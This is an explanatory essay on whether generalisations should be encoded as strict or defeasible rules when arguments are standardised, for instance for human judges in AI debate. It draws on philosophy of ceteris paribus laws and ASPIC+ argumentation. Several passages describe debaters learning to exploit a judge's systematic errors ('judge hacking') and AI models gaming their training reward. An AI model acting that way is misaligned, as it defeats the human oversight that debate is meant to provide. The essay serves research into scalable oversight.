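# Strict or defeasible: how the encoding of a generalisation can settle an argument

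## Generalisations, standard forms and judges

A generalisation is a sentence about what holds across many cases, such as "birds fly" or "higher prices mean lower sales". Most arguments about business, medicine or public policy rely on at least one, and the people who make them seldom say how many exceptions they would tolerate. This does little harm in conversation, because a listener can ask. It matters more when somebody rewrites the argument in a fixed format for a judge, because the rewriter has to choose a definite wording. If one rewriter writes "all" and another writes "normally", a single exception may refute the first version but barely weaken the second. This choice has practical importance for AI safety researchers, because language models can now do the rewriting and one proposed way of supervising advanced AI depends on people judging arguments that AI systems have written.

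### The price example

In an invented case, somebody claims that, other things being equal, raising a product's price reduces its sales, and has records of 40 price rises as evidence. Sales fell after 34 of them but not after the other 6, one of which was Firm B's. Firm A is about to raise its price. Question 1 is whether A's sales will fall. Question 2 is whether the generalisation is true.

Suppose an analyst uses the generalisation to argue that A will sell less, and an opponent replies that firm B raised its price and kept its sales. If the analyst wrote "all price rises reduce sales", B shows that this premise is false, and the argument about A fails. If the analyst wrote "normally, price rises reduce sales", the analyst can accept the facts about B and keep the argument, because six exceptions in forty are compatible with "normally" and nobody has given a reason to think that A is like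 B.

So the two wordings lead to opposite answers to Question 2. On Question 1, "normally" supports a provisional yes, while "all" supports neither yes nor no once firm B has come up. A's sales may still fall, and judging by the records they probably will, but the argument using "all" no longer gives any reason to expect it. A hurried judge could easily conclude from that argument's failure that A's sales will hold up, even though the opponent offered almost no support for that conclusion.

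Firm B is a contrary case, because the price went up and sales did not go down. A contrary case is a counterexample if it shows the generalisation to be false, and an exception if the generalisation is true despite it. B's sales figures alone are not enough to determine which it is, because that also depends on what the generalisation meant.

Under a universal (or strict) encoding, the generalisation holds in every case, so any contrary case is a counterexample. A default (or defeasible) encoding lets us draw the conclusion unless something shows that the case is exceptional. "Defeasible" means only that later information may defeat the conclusion. A default can still be wrong. If sales had held up after 34 of the 40 price rises, "normally" would be very hard to defend. Logicians have exact versions of both encodings, but the words "all" and "normally" are enough to show the difference.

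### Argument standardisation

Argument standardisation means rewriting an argument from ordinary language as listed premises, inference steps and a conclusion in a fixed format. Textbooks on critical thinking teach much the same exercise as "argument reconstruction". The analyst might have said this:

> Firm A is kidding itself if it thinks it can put its price up and sell as much as it does now. Other things being equal, you charge more for a product and you sell less of it.

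In standard form it could become:

1. All price rises reduce sales of the product.
2. Firm A is about to raise the price of its product.
3. Therefore, firm A's sales will fall (from 1 and 2).

The standardiser (the person or AI system doing the rewriting) could just as well have written "Normally, a price rise reduces sales of the product" on the first line and "So, presumably, firm A's sales will fall" on the last.

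A judge who has to rule on dozens of arguments can compare them more easily if each is given as a list with the same layout. The list shows all the premises, including any that the speaker left unsaid, and an opponent can object to a line by its number. It may also make verdicts more consistent. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rate the factual correctness of criticisms that reviewers had made of papers submitted to an AI conference. Ratings diverged when a criticism mixed true premises with false ones, or relied on an unstated false one, because each annotator decided individually which premises mattered most. The researchers then used a language model to break each criticism into explicit and implicit premises, and collected ratings for each premise separately.

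Agreement between the human experts and the models rose. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well a model identified the criticisms that experts had marked as misinformed, GPT-5 went from 0.218 to 0.481 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.137 to 0.466. These figures are still moderate, and agreement between a model and a panel of experts is not quite the same as agreement between two human judges. In this scoring, a criticism counted as sound only if every premise was true, so the price argument fails if line 1 contains "all", whatever the merits of the rest.

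The list also drops "other things being equal", so a judge who sees only the three lines cannot know that the speaker hedged. It drops "kidding itself" too, which probably doesn't affect the logic, though the phrase showed how sure the speaker was. And the premises now look equally firm, although line 2 reports one company's plan, which anyone could check, and line 1 covers every price rise there has ever been.

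Software can already do this kind of rewriting at scale. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built an engine they call GAAR, which works in a loop:

- A language model looks for fallacies in the text and drafts a list of premises and a conclusion.
- The model translates the draft into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion strictly follows.
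- If it does, the program discards premises that no proof uses, and the model translates the remainder back into English.
- A model then judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of padding, and sends it back for another try if it is not.

Even an argument that was never meant to be conclusive has to pass the same logical check, since the engine exempts only arguments with formal fallacies. GAAR makes such an argument pass by adding a premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. In the researchers' tests, every GAAR reconstruction passed, compared with 59% when they simply prompted the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reconstruct the arguments.

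Passing that check is little evidence that the list matches what the speaker meant, and the researchers had trouble with such mismatches. Their earlier engine tended to turn inductive arguments, which reason from observed cases to a general claim, into deductive ones. In one of their examples, the premise "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" became the overly general "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". Their accuracy criterion is partly meant to catch such errors.

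Even a careful reconstruction contains much that the speaker never said. GAAR processed 3,175 arguments averaging about 270 words and produced about 8 premises for each, of which 41% were implicit in the original. For the short entries in the 2010 edition of a debaters' handbook, the share was 52%. The standardiser has to word each implicit premise, which includes choosing between "all" and "normally".

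### Debate before a human judge

Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of their output, which becomes difficult once those people cannot check the output. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an answer in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less expert judge decides which is right. The judge is a person in the original proposal, though many experiments use a weaker AI model instead.

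*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate can be used as a training method. The judge's verdict determines the reward, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. The hope is that honesty wins, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Such debates are typically recursive, to save the judge's time. The debaters narrow their dispute to one sub-question after another, and the judge rules only on the last. A long argument about firm A's pricing could so be decided by a ruling on the single sentence "raising a product's price reduces its sales".

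The evidence that debate helps human judges is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules or supersonic aircraft. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Results for AI models as judges were mixed. Debate has also been used to train models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, gave the first evidence that this makes them less prone to gaming their reward than standard training on AI feedback.

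After the debates in that experiment, people were still wrong about two times in five. Random mistakes are tolerable because they tend to cancel out when a protocol asks more questions or more people. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, addresses mistakes that recur on the same kind of question. Even if a judge is wrong on only one everyday question in a hundred, debaters who train against this judge may learn to steer their disputes towards that kind of question, and the judge's accuracy elsewhere then gives no protection. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking".

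If judges habitually take "X causes Y" to mean "X always causes Y", they make an error of this recurring kind. A debater with one counterexample could then defeat almost any causal generalisation, true or not.

Adding judges is the obvious remedy, but standard forms can limit how much it helps. In a talk abstract, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that pooling their votes can amplify a bias they share. Experiments with AI panels by Carro and colleagues are consistent with this. When the judges were copies of one model and the majority held the same planted false belief, voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not help. Jurors who hear the price argument in the analyst's own words may interpret it in different ways, but if they all receive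 a sheet on which line 1 begins with "All", they are likely to make the same mistake.

### What exists so far

Standardising arguments for debate judges is only a proposal, since no published system appears to do it. GAAR produces training material for language models, and the engine behind *ReviewScore* serves peer review. The proposal would fit easily enough into existing theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments, and a requirement to submit numbered premises would be one more rule.

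Two other projects come closer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) borrows from human mediation by having AI experts reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This changes what the judge has to decide, but it does not put each side's case in a common format. An undated project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes software that simulates debates and systematically varies the structure and presentation of the arguments, so that researchers can study how people judge them. This is probably the closest to a test of the idea, and its experiments are still running.

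The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attributes systematic error in human supervision to, among other things, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning. It calls for trials of debate with human participants, partly because earlier trials exposed flaws in the rules, such as allowing debaters to win by using ambiguous language. It does not suggest rewriting arguments in a standard form. One proposed experiment would measure whether small changes in the input to an oversight protocol produce drastically different outcomes, and AISI knows of no earlier work on that question with human subjects. Replacing "all" with "normally" on one line of the price argument is a very small change, but it reverses the correct answer to Question 2.

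## What "other things being equal" leaves undecided

The analyst hedged the claim about prices with "other things being equal", which philosophers often give in Latin as *ceteris paribus*. By adding this clause, the analyst conceded that sales may hold up when other things are not equal, so a plain "all" would misreport the claim. But the clause leaves open which other things matter, and whether they have to stay the same, be absent or merely be normal. Writers on economics have used such clauses since at least 1295, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), and philosophers still disagree about what the clauses mean.

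### False or trivial?

The disagreement starts from a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange set out in 1993. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) illustrates it with the law that when demand for a product rises and supply stays constant, its price rises. Without a qualifying clause, this is almost certainly false, because a natural disaster may disrupt the market, or the sellers may not notice the extra demand. An economist can add "unless there is a natural disaster" and "unless sellers are unaware of the demand", but will never finish the list. Adding "unless something interferes" covers every case, but then the law seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

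The price sentence has the same problem. Firm B refutes it if it has no "other things being equal" clause. If the clause is open-ended, the analyst can say that something must have interfered at B, but could say the same if sales had held up after all 40 price rises. If no sales figures could count against the sentence, it gives no reason to expect anything of firm A.

Some clauses are harmless because the speaker could easily spell them out. A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless somebody is hammering on its ends, has encased it in something rigid, and so on. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) point out that physicists can replace this list with the single condition that no external stress acts on the bar.

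Economists can seldom state the missing condition in full. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggested that the context supplies it, for instance that the prices of other goods and people's tastes for them stay the same. Earman and Roberts find it implausible that any condition in purely economic terms could make such a law free of exceptions. If a fire shuts a rival's warehouse in the week firm B raises its price, B may keep its sales although no other price has moved and nobody's tastes have changed.

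### Replies to the dilemma

Lange (2002) argues in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws* that an open-ended clause can have a definite meaning if people share an understanding of what counts as a disturbing factor. His main example is the chemical law that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby breaks the law because chromium atoms randomly replace aluminium atoms, and polyoxyethylene does so because its chains vary in length. A chemist who knows these exceptions can give reasons for or against treating another substance as relevantly similar, even though nobody has written down a full list.

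Most importantly, the chemist can give those reasons without first checking whether the substance obeys the law. Lange contrasts the chemist with a man who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. The man explains that the clause covers muddy tracks, leg injuries and anything similar. He then fails on a dry track and in good health, and blames the date, the third Sunday in March. Nothing in his examples makes that date relevant, so his clause has no definite meaning.

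Earman and Roberts worried that scientists could quietly change what counts as interference whenever awkward data came in. Lange replies that explicit wording does not guarantee against this either, because people can reinterpret it. This seems right for chemists, who have the same training and know the same standard cases. His reply is less reassuring for two debaters and a judge. They may not share such a background, and each debater gains by reading the clause more broadly or more narrowly.

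Lange also holds that the clause need only cover factors that are common enough, and large enough in their effects, to matter for the purpose at hand. A comet that wiped out life on Earth would upset any law of supply and price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in presenting his view, but economists can safely ignore that possibility. A law can therefore be reliable without being strictly true. Six failures in forty might be tolerable for a rough sales forecast, but not for a company that had planned for a fall in sales and would go bankrupt if they held steady.

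In a different reply, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey let the speaker leave the exceptions unlisted. They compare the clause to a cheque, because whoever uses it promises to explain every contrary case, possibly later, by some factor independent of the law. That factor must also explain something besides the failure. If firm B's main rival closed down that month, the closure would explain B's steady sales and also why other local firms gained customers. Saying that B's customers are unusually loyal would not meet this requirement if the only evidence of their loyalty was that they kept buying.

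This test is good at catching excuses, but it passes far too many generalisations. Earman and Roberts apply it to "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains both the failure and some of the sphere's thermal properties. So the sentence passes, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Drewery (1998), in *Generics, Laws and Context*, finds the same problem with "cats are black", since a ginger cat's genes explain both its colour and its short hair. "Other things being equal, repainting a shop front reduces sales" would probably pass too, as long as somebody could explain each case where a repainted shop's sales held up. The test doesn't check whether the price rise, or the paint, makes a difference.

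Other philosophers take "other things being equal" to mean "normally". This reading explains why nobody asserts that, other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky. The sentence would be true if the clause excluded everything that produces clouds, but a cloudless sky is not the normal state. Gerhard Schurz holds that a normality claim implies that most cases conform, so it can be tested against records. He argues from evolution, in a broad sense that includes culture, that organisms and institutions would have died out if they had not been in their normal state most of the time. Wolfgang Spohn instead takes normal conditions to be those that a rational person expects to hold, or at least does not rule out.

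Schurz's argument works better for birds than for price rises, because nothing has selected price rises for their tendency to reduce sales. An analyst who writes "normally" about prices therefore has to support the claim with records or with a theory of how buyers behave.

### The sceptics

Earman and his co-authors think all these repairs are unnecessary. They object mainly that the clause makes a claim untestable. If we know that price rises reduce sales, other things being equal, and that A is raising its price, we still cannot deduce that A's sales will fall. We cannot deduce a probability either, because nobody has specified how often other things fail to be equal.

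Earman and colleagues regard sentences qualified by "other things being equal" as useful shorthand. Suppose a cancer specialist says that, other things being equal, smoking causes cancer. Asked why, she could cite the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and laboratory tests in which compounds from tobacco smoke made cells cancerous. Those findings are precise and testable, and Earman and colleagues cannot see what the original sentence would add to them. Earman and Roberts likewise propose that social scientists actually test statistical claims, for example that two variables are correlated in a stated population after controlling for certain others.

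This is sound advice for anyone who has the findings, but they still need to generalise. Firm A is not in the records, and a statistic about 40 other price rises bears on A only if A is similar enough. The two camps may also be closer than they look. Earman and Roberts themselves allow that a generalisation can work much like a law if it is approximately true in most of its intended applications and somebody can specify what "most of the intended applications" covers. Reutlinger and Unterhuber (2014), in *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws*, report that Roberts has since defended a positive account, on which these sentences are vague statistical claims.

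### Five readings of the price sentence

A standardiser who has to write line 1 of the price argument could choose among at least five versions.

| Reading | Possible wording of line 1 | What firm B proves |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All price rises reduce sales. | The line is false. |
| Universal with listed exceptions | All price rises reduce sales, unless rivals raise their prices too or the product is a status symbol. | The line is false if B fits neither exception. If B fits one, it proves nothing. |
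| Normality | Normally, price rises reduce sales. | Some price rises fail to reduce sales, which the line allows. |
| Statistical | Sales fell after 34 of the 40 recorded price rises. | Nothing new, since B is already one of the other six. |
| Comparative | If a product's price rises and everything else stays the same, its sales fall. | The line is false if nothing else changed at B. If something else did, B is irrelevant. |

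Reutlinger and Unterhuber use Michael Strevens's distinction between narrowing a generalisation and softening it. A list of exceptions narrows the generalisation, which is still strict but covers fewer cases, so its defender has to show that B is not one of the cases covered. A statistic softens the generalisation, so B is still covered and counts as a miss, but the defender doesn't have to explain it. Normality accounts can do either. If "normally" means "in all normal conditions", something must have been abnormal at B, but if it means "in most cases", B may have been ordinary.

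The statistical line is true of the records, but the analyst needs it to hold for cases outside them. Sales fell in 85% of the 40 recorded cases. If those cases were a random sample of price rises like A's, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 71% to 93%, and A's sales would probably fall. But if all 40 firms sold soft drinks and A sells insulin, the figure is a poor guide to A.

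The comparative reading is closest to the literal meaning of "other things being equal", and it is stricter about evidence than it looks. It requires everything that might affect sales to stay the same, except the price and whatever results from the price rise. Suppose a rival raised its price at the same time as B. B is still a fair test if the rival was responding to B, because the rival's increase was then an effect of B's decision. But if the rival was passing on higher wages, other things were not equal, and B does not count as a test.

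The same standard may also rule out the 34 cases that seemed to support the analyst. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, observes that many laws of this kind appear to have no instances, because things are never equal in the way required. Planets are supposed to move in ellipses, for example, but other bodies always disturb them. Costs, seasons and competitors change all the time, so perhaps other things were not equal for any of the 40 price rises. It would be unfair to discard B for this reason and keep the 34.

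An experiment can avoid this difficulty. A retailer could divide its shops into two groups at random, raise the price in one group and compare sales. Apart from the price and chance differences, the groups will be alike, even in respects nobody has thought of. This is a good answer to the objection that the comparative reading is untestable, although the result applies most securely to shops like those in the experiment. Few comparative claims hold in all circumstances, so even this reading may need a list of exceptions or a "normally" in front of it.

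The comparative reading implies only that firm A will sell less than it would have sold at the old price. If the whole market is growing fast, A could raise its price, lose some customers because of it and still sell more than last year. To answer Question 1, the analyst would have to add the assumption that nothing else affecting A's sales will change much.

### Generics

Speakers often leave the clause out altogether. "Raising a product's price reduces its sales" is then a generic, like "birds fly", with no word to indicate how many cases it covers. Linguists commonly represent such sentences with a silent operator called Gen, which takes two parts:

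Gen *x* [*x* is a price rise] [*x* reduces sales]

The first bracket, the restrictor, picks out the cases under discussion. The second, the matrix (or nuclear scope), gives the property the speaker ascribes to them. Gen takes the place of "all" or "most", and it is difficult to work out what it means.

Holding in most cases is neither necessary nor sufficient for a generalisation to be true "other things being equal". "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only adult females, a minority of ducks, lay them. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, or at least very odd, although roughly nine in ten Canadians are. Drewery gives similar examples. Turtles are long-lived, although most of them die within minutes of hatching. She once noticed that nearly all the books on her third shelf had green covers, but she had put them there haphazardly, so "books on the third shelf have green covers" expresses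 no real regularity.

Drewery concludes that the truth of a generic depends on which cases have the property, not on how many do. A speaker who says that chickens lay eggs silently sets aside the males and the immature females. Drewery makes such exceptions relative to the property, since these birds are not abnormal chickens in general. If "chickens lay eggs" meant that all normal chickens do, it would follow that all normal chickens are female. Similarly, a penguin is an exceptional bird with respect to flying, but a mature female penguin may be unexceptional with respect to laying eggs.

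On her account, "Fs are Gs" is true if every F that is not exceptional with respect to being G is G, both in the actual world and in possible worlds where the same things count as exceptional. Including possible worlds rules out accidental generalisations. If accidents had left every surviving tiger with three legs, a new cub would still very probably be born with four, so "tigers have three legs" would not be true.

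The same reasoning applies to the price records. If all 34 falls happened during a recession that would have cut sales anyway, the majority is accidental and gives the generic little support. Conversely, if firms tended to raise prices only when demand was surging, sales might go up after most price rises, even though each rise drove some customers away. So the 34 cases do not establish the generic, any more than the other 6 refute it.

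Drewery's account requires us to decide first which cases are exceptional, and she accepts that this decision depends partly on our interests and can change. She suggests that "cats are black or white" may have been true two centuries ago, with the occasional new colouring as an exception, whereas ginger cats are now counterexamples. How readers and language models actually interpret generics is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

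### Exception or counterexample?

Taken together, these accounts suggest some tests for deciding whether B is an exception:

- Somebody can identify the unusual factor at B without looking at B's sales (Lange's condition).
- The factor explains something else as well (Pietroski and Rey's condition).
- Where the factor is absent, price rises really do make a difference to sales. The spherical conductors fail here.
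- The factor is uncommon among the cases that the generalisation is meant for.
- Nobody can produce such failures at will. Earman and Roberts, following Peter Mott, hold that a hedged generalisation is false if people can systematically produce violations of it. If any firm could keep its sales by raising its price in small monthly steps, the generalisation would need an explicit limit.

The closure of B's main rival would probably pass all of these tests. Anyone could look it up in a business register, it has other effects, and rivals seldom close in the same month as a price rise. The appeal to loyal customers would fail if the sales figures were the only evidence for them.

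It also helps to compare the six contrary cases. If their explanations are unrelated, they look like ordinary exceptions. If all six firms sold luxury watches, the generalisation probably doesn't hold for luxury goods, and it would be better to say so in line 1. Whether A sells luxury goods then becomes the most important fact about it.

Sometimes an investigator examines B closely and finds nothing unusual. On the comparative reading, this is fairly strong evidence that B is a counterexample, though not proof, because the investigator may have missed something. On the statistical reading, the finding hardly matters. Pietroski and Rey would say that the analyst still has to explain B.

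### What wording and context rule out

A standardiser therefore has some freedom in choosing among the five readings, but the speaker's wording can rule some out. If the speaker said "every", "always" or "without exception", a default encoding would protect the claim from counterexamples that the speaker chose to let count against it. "Usually" and "in most cases" rule out both a universal encoding and a purely comparative one, since they describe how often sales fall, not what the price rise contributes.

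The subject matter can determine whether a bare generic is strict or defeasible. "Primes are odd" has the same form as "birds fly", but it is a mathematical claim, so a single counterexample, the number 2, refutes it. In biology or business, almost every useful generalisation has exceptions, so reading a generic as an unqualified "all" requires positive evidence that the speaker meant it that way.

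The analyst said "other things being equal", which excludes the plain universal. The evidence also counts against it, because a speaker who cites 34 cases out of 40 knows about the other 6. The phrase excludes the bare count too, since nobody held anything equal in compiling the records. A list of exceptions would be legitimate only if the analyst, or others in the field, already had one in mind. Otherwise the standardiser would be inventing a claim and attributing it to the analyst.

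This leaves the normality and comparative readings. "Other things being equal" suggests the comparative reading, but the analyst predicted firm A's actual sales, which requires something like "normally". In conversation it is easy to slide from one to the other. The analyst can dismiss firm B because other things were not equal there, and then apply the generalisation to A as if other things were bound to be equal. A standard form can prevent this if line 1 has only one of the two meanings throughout. With "normally", the analyst has to defend the claim that price rises usually affect sales this way. With the comparative wording, the argument needs another premise, that nothing else affecting A's sales will change much, and an opponent can attack that premise without mentioning B.

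## How a universal encoding turns one contrary case into a refutation

The analyst's hedge rules out a plain universal, but a standardiser in a hurry may write one anyway.

First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", makes the consequences exact. Let R(x) mean that firm x raises its price and F(x) that its sales fall, and let a and b stand for firms A and B. The universal encoding is then:

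∀x(R(x) → F(x))

In words, for every firm x, if x raises its price, then its sales fall.

### The derivation

Firm B raised its price and its sales did not fall. Together with the generalisation, these two facts lead to a contradiction in three steps:

1. ∀x(R(x) → F(x)) (the generalisation)
2. R(b) (firm B raised its price)
3. ¬F(b) (firm B's sales did not fall)
4. R(b) → F(b) (from 1, because what holds for every firm holds for B)
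5. F(b) (from 2 and 4)
6. F(b) ∧ ¬F(b) (from 3 and 5)

Lines 1 to 3 cannot all be true, so anyone who accepts the facts about B has to give up line 1. The 34 price rises that did reduce sales do not affect this conclusion, and neither would any number of additional ones.

Learning more about B does not remove the contradiction either. First-order logic is monotonic, so whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when the analyst adds more. Discovering that B's main rival closed that month would be a good reason to treat B as an exception to a generalisation qualified by "normally", but not to a universal one.

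The argument about firm A derives F(a) from line 1 and R(a). The step is still valid, but line 1 is no longer available as a premise. The remaining premises, R(a), R(b) and ¬F(b), entail neither F(a) nor ¬F(a). So the answer to Question 2 is no, and Question 1 stays open.

It is easy to read too much into that "no". To deny line 1 is only to say that at least one firm raised its price without losing sales:

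∃x(R(x) ∧ ¬F(x))

Firm B alone makes it true that not all price rises reduce sales. A judge who concludes from this that "price rises do not reduce sales" has changed the claim, and only the changed claim would count against the forecast for A.

Lines 1 to 3 should also be kept apart for a technical reason. They contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so together they would prove both that A's sales will fall and that they won't. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) therefore requires the premises of a classical argument to be consistent and each to be needed for the conclusion. Under this definition, the price dispute contains two arguments. One derives F(a) from line 1 and R(a). The other derives the denial of line 1 from the facts about B, and so attacks the first.

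But any two of the same three lines refute the third. If the generalisation is true and B raised its price, then B's sales fell and the sales figures are wrong. If the generalisation is true and B's sales held up, then B did not raise its price. Most people would trust the records and drop the generalisation, but that judgement about the evidence is not part of the derivation. A formal system needs some way to mark which lines are open to challenge.

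### ASPIC+ and its three kinds of attack

In the ASPIC+ framework, the user supplies premises and rules, and arguments are chains of rules that start from premises. The framework grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, and Modgil and Prakken's *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* describes it in full.

A premise is either an ordinary premise, which is uncertain and so open to attack, or an axiom, which cannot be attacked. A rule is either strict or defeasible. Anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule must accept its conclusion, no matter what. If the rule is defeasible, they must accept the conclusion unless there is a good reason not to. ASPIC+ uses a single arrow for strict rules (R(x) → F(x)) and a double arrow for defeasible ones (R(x) ⇒ F(x)). The single arrow also appears in the formula for the generalisation, but there it is part of a sentence that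 can be true or false, whereas in a rule it permits an inference from the conditions to the conclusion.

Suppose the analyst argues from the ordinary premise R(a), by the defeasible rule, to F(a). An opponent can attack this in three ways:

- To undermine the argument is to attack an ordinary premise. Firm A's board has cancelled the price rise.
- To rebut it is to argue for the opposite of a conclusion that rests on a defeasible step. Firm A has just won a large contract, so its sales will not fall.
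- To undercut it is to argue that a defeasible rule does not apply in this case. Firm A sells insulin, and its customers cannot do without it.

The undercutting argument does not show that A's sales will hold up. It only removes a reason for thinking that they will fall.

An attack that undermines or rebuts an argument fails if the part it attacks is strictly stronger than the attacking argument, according to preferences that the user also supplies. Undercutting needs no such comparison. Modgil and Prakken (2018) reason in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that an undercutting argument already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so letting a preference for the inference override it would be contradictory.

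In ASPIC+, the user decides whether a sentence becomes a premise or a rule, and of which kind. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, say that users may choose any rules they like, "good or bad". Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, use a language model to translate facts, assumptions and rules from plain English into candidate formal statements for a close relative of ASPIC+. The user confirms each statement, and a conventional, deterministic program then works out which arguments stand. If the user has approved "all" where the speaker meant "normally", the program will compute the consequences of "all".

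### How strictness can protect a claim

A standardiser who has chosen a universal can enter it as an ordinary premise. If the facts about B are axioms, then, as in the derivation, the argument from B to the denial of the generalisation uses only axioms and strict steps. Modgil and Prakken require any reasonable ordering to rank such an argument above every fallible one. It undermines the generalisation and so also defeats the forecast for A, which depends on that generalisation.

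But the standardiser could also enter the universal as a strict rule, R(x) → F(x), which opponents cannot attack. They can attack only ordinary premises, defeasible steps and the conclusions of defeasible steps. They cannot even state their objection inside the system, because arguing that a rule does not apply requires the rule to have a name, and only defeasible rules can have names. As a result, they cannot raise Question 2 in the debate.

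Some logicians dislike strict rules about particular subjects such as prices. They would keep strict rules for logic itself and write the generalisation as a formula among the premises. Question 2 then arises again only if the formula is an ordinary premise, because an axiom, like a strict rule, cannot be attacked.

What happens to firm B when the generalisation is a strict rule? The answer depends partly on transposition, which means turning a strict rule round. From R(x) → F(x) we get:

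¬F(x) → ¬R(x)

If price rises reduce sales without exception, a firm whose sales did not fall cannot have raised its price. Transposing a rule with several conditions in this way produces one new rule per condition. If the conclusion is false and all the other conditions hold, the remaining condition must be false. Modgil and Prakken recommend including all transpositions of every strict rule, since the transpositions follow from what "strict" means.

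Suppose that B's price rise is a matter of public record, so R(b) is an axiom, but the only evidence about its sales is a statement by its finance director, which is an ordinary premise. The strict rule leads from R(b) to F(b), and this argument has no fallible part. It successfully undermines the director's statement. The statement contradicts F(b), but nobody can rebut a conclusion that rests on a strict step. The transposed rule leads from steady sales to ¬R(b), but R(b) is an axiom, so this argument can't defeat it. The system therefore concludes that B's sales fell and that the director is wrong. If the standardiser treats the other five contrary cases in the same way, the system will conclude that sales fell after all 40 price rises.

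That would be the right response if the rule belonged to arithmetic. Hunter uses the rule that all multiples of ten are even to show that 77, which is not even, is not a multiple of ten. If someone claims to have found an odd multiple of ten, we can reject the claim without checking it. The price rule is far less certain, but the system cannot distinguish the two kinds of rule.

If both facts are contestable, each can be used against the other. For example, a trade magazine may have reported the price rise, while a sales ledger shows steady sales. The strict rule leads from the magazine report to F(b), which undermines the ledger. The transposed rule leads from the ledger to ¬R(b), which undermines the report. Neither argument contains a defeasible rule, so on the standard ways of ranking arguments the outcome depends on which premise is more reliable. The system concludes that B never raised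 its price if the user prefers the ledger, and that B's sales fell if the user prefers the magazine. With no preference, a cautious evaluation accepts neither conclusion. The system keeps the generalisation whatever the user prefers, and it accepts the argument about A as long as nobody successfully attacks R(a).

When both facts are axioms, the system accepts both ¬F(b) and F(b), the latter as a strict consequence of R(b), and no argument can attack either. If its strict rules include all of classical logic, it also accepts everything else, including both answers to Question 1. Modgil and Prakken exclude such cases by requiring the axioms to remain consistent after every strict rule has been applied. The framework does not repair a knowledge base that fails this test, so a person has to withdraw one of the facts or the rule. The sensible choice here is to withdraw the rule. B then refutes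 the generalisation, but through a decision made outside the system.

The contradiction is probably the least harmful of these outcomes, provided that somebody checks for it. If a false strict rule overrules good evidence in the finance director's case, the output is consistent, and a reader who sees only the conclusions would have no reason to suspect an error.

### Why nobody can rebut a strict conclusion

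ASPIC+ does not let the director avoid this by rebutting F(b) directly, for two reasons. One is again the meaning of "strict". If the conditions of a strict rule guarantee its conclusion, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a condition, and should say which.

The other reason is that systems without this restriction can accept conclusions that contradict one another. In *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, Caminada and Amgoud (2007) give the example of John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. Under two defeasible rules, the ring suggests that he is married and the late nights suggest that he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

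In the unrepaired system, which lacked transpositions, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other. Nothing attacks the earlier conclusions that he is married and that he is a bachelor, so a cautious evaluation accepts both. A user who then applied the strict rules by hand would conclude that John both has a wife and has none.

Transposition supplies the missing attacks by adding the rules that John is not a bachelor if he has a wife and not married if he has no wife. A cautious evaluation then accepts neither claim about his status. But transposition is not enough for more permissive evaluations, which look for any set of arguments that can defend itself. If arguments may rebut strict conclusions, the argument that John is a bachelor can attack the strict conclusion that he is not one, and the argument that he is married can likewise attack the strict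 conclusion that he is not married. Together, the two arguments can defend themselves against every attack, so a married bachelor is again an acceptable position. This defence fails if such rebuttals are forbidden.

These results concern rules that are properly strict, such as definitions. Nobody wants to accept that John is married but deny that he has a wife. The results don't justify the finance director's defeat, because "price rises reduce sales" is not true by definition and should not have been encoded as a strict rule. If it were defeasible, the director could rebut its conclusion about B.

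Caminada and Amgoud also looked at a more powerful repair, which adds every strict rule that classical logic would license. With those rules, if two people disagreed about one matter, anyone could use their contradictory premises to construct an argument against any unrelated claim. Transposition adds far fewer rules and avoids this problem.

### Uncertain premises or uncertain steps

The director's defeat does not show that deductive reasoning is unsuitable for arguments about prices, because a standardiser could keep every step deductive and treat every premise as open to attack. Logicians have long disagreed about whether this is good enough for everyday arguments.

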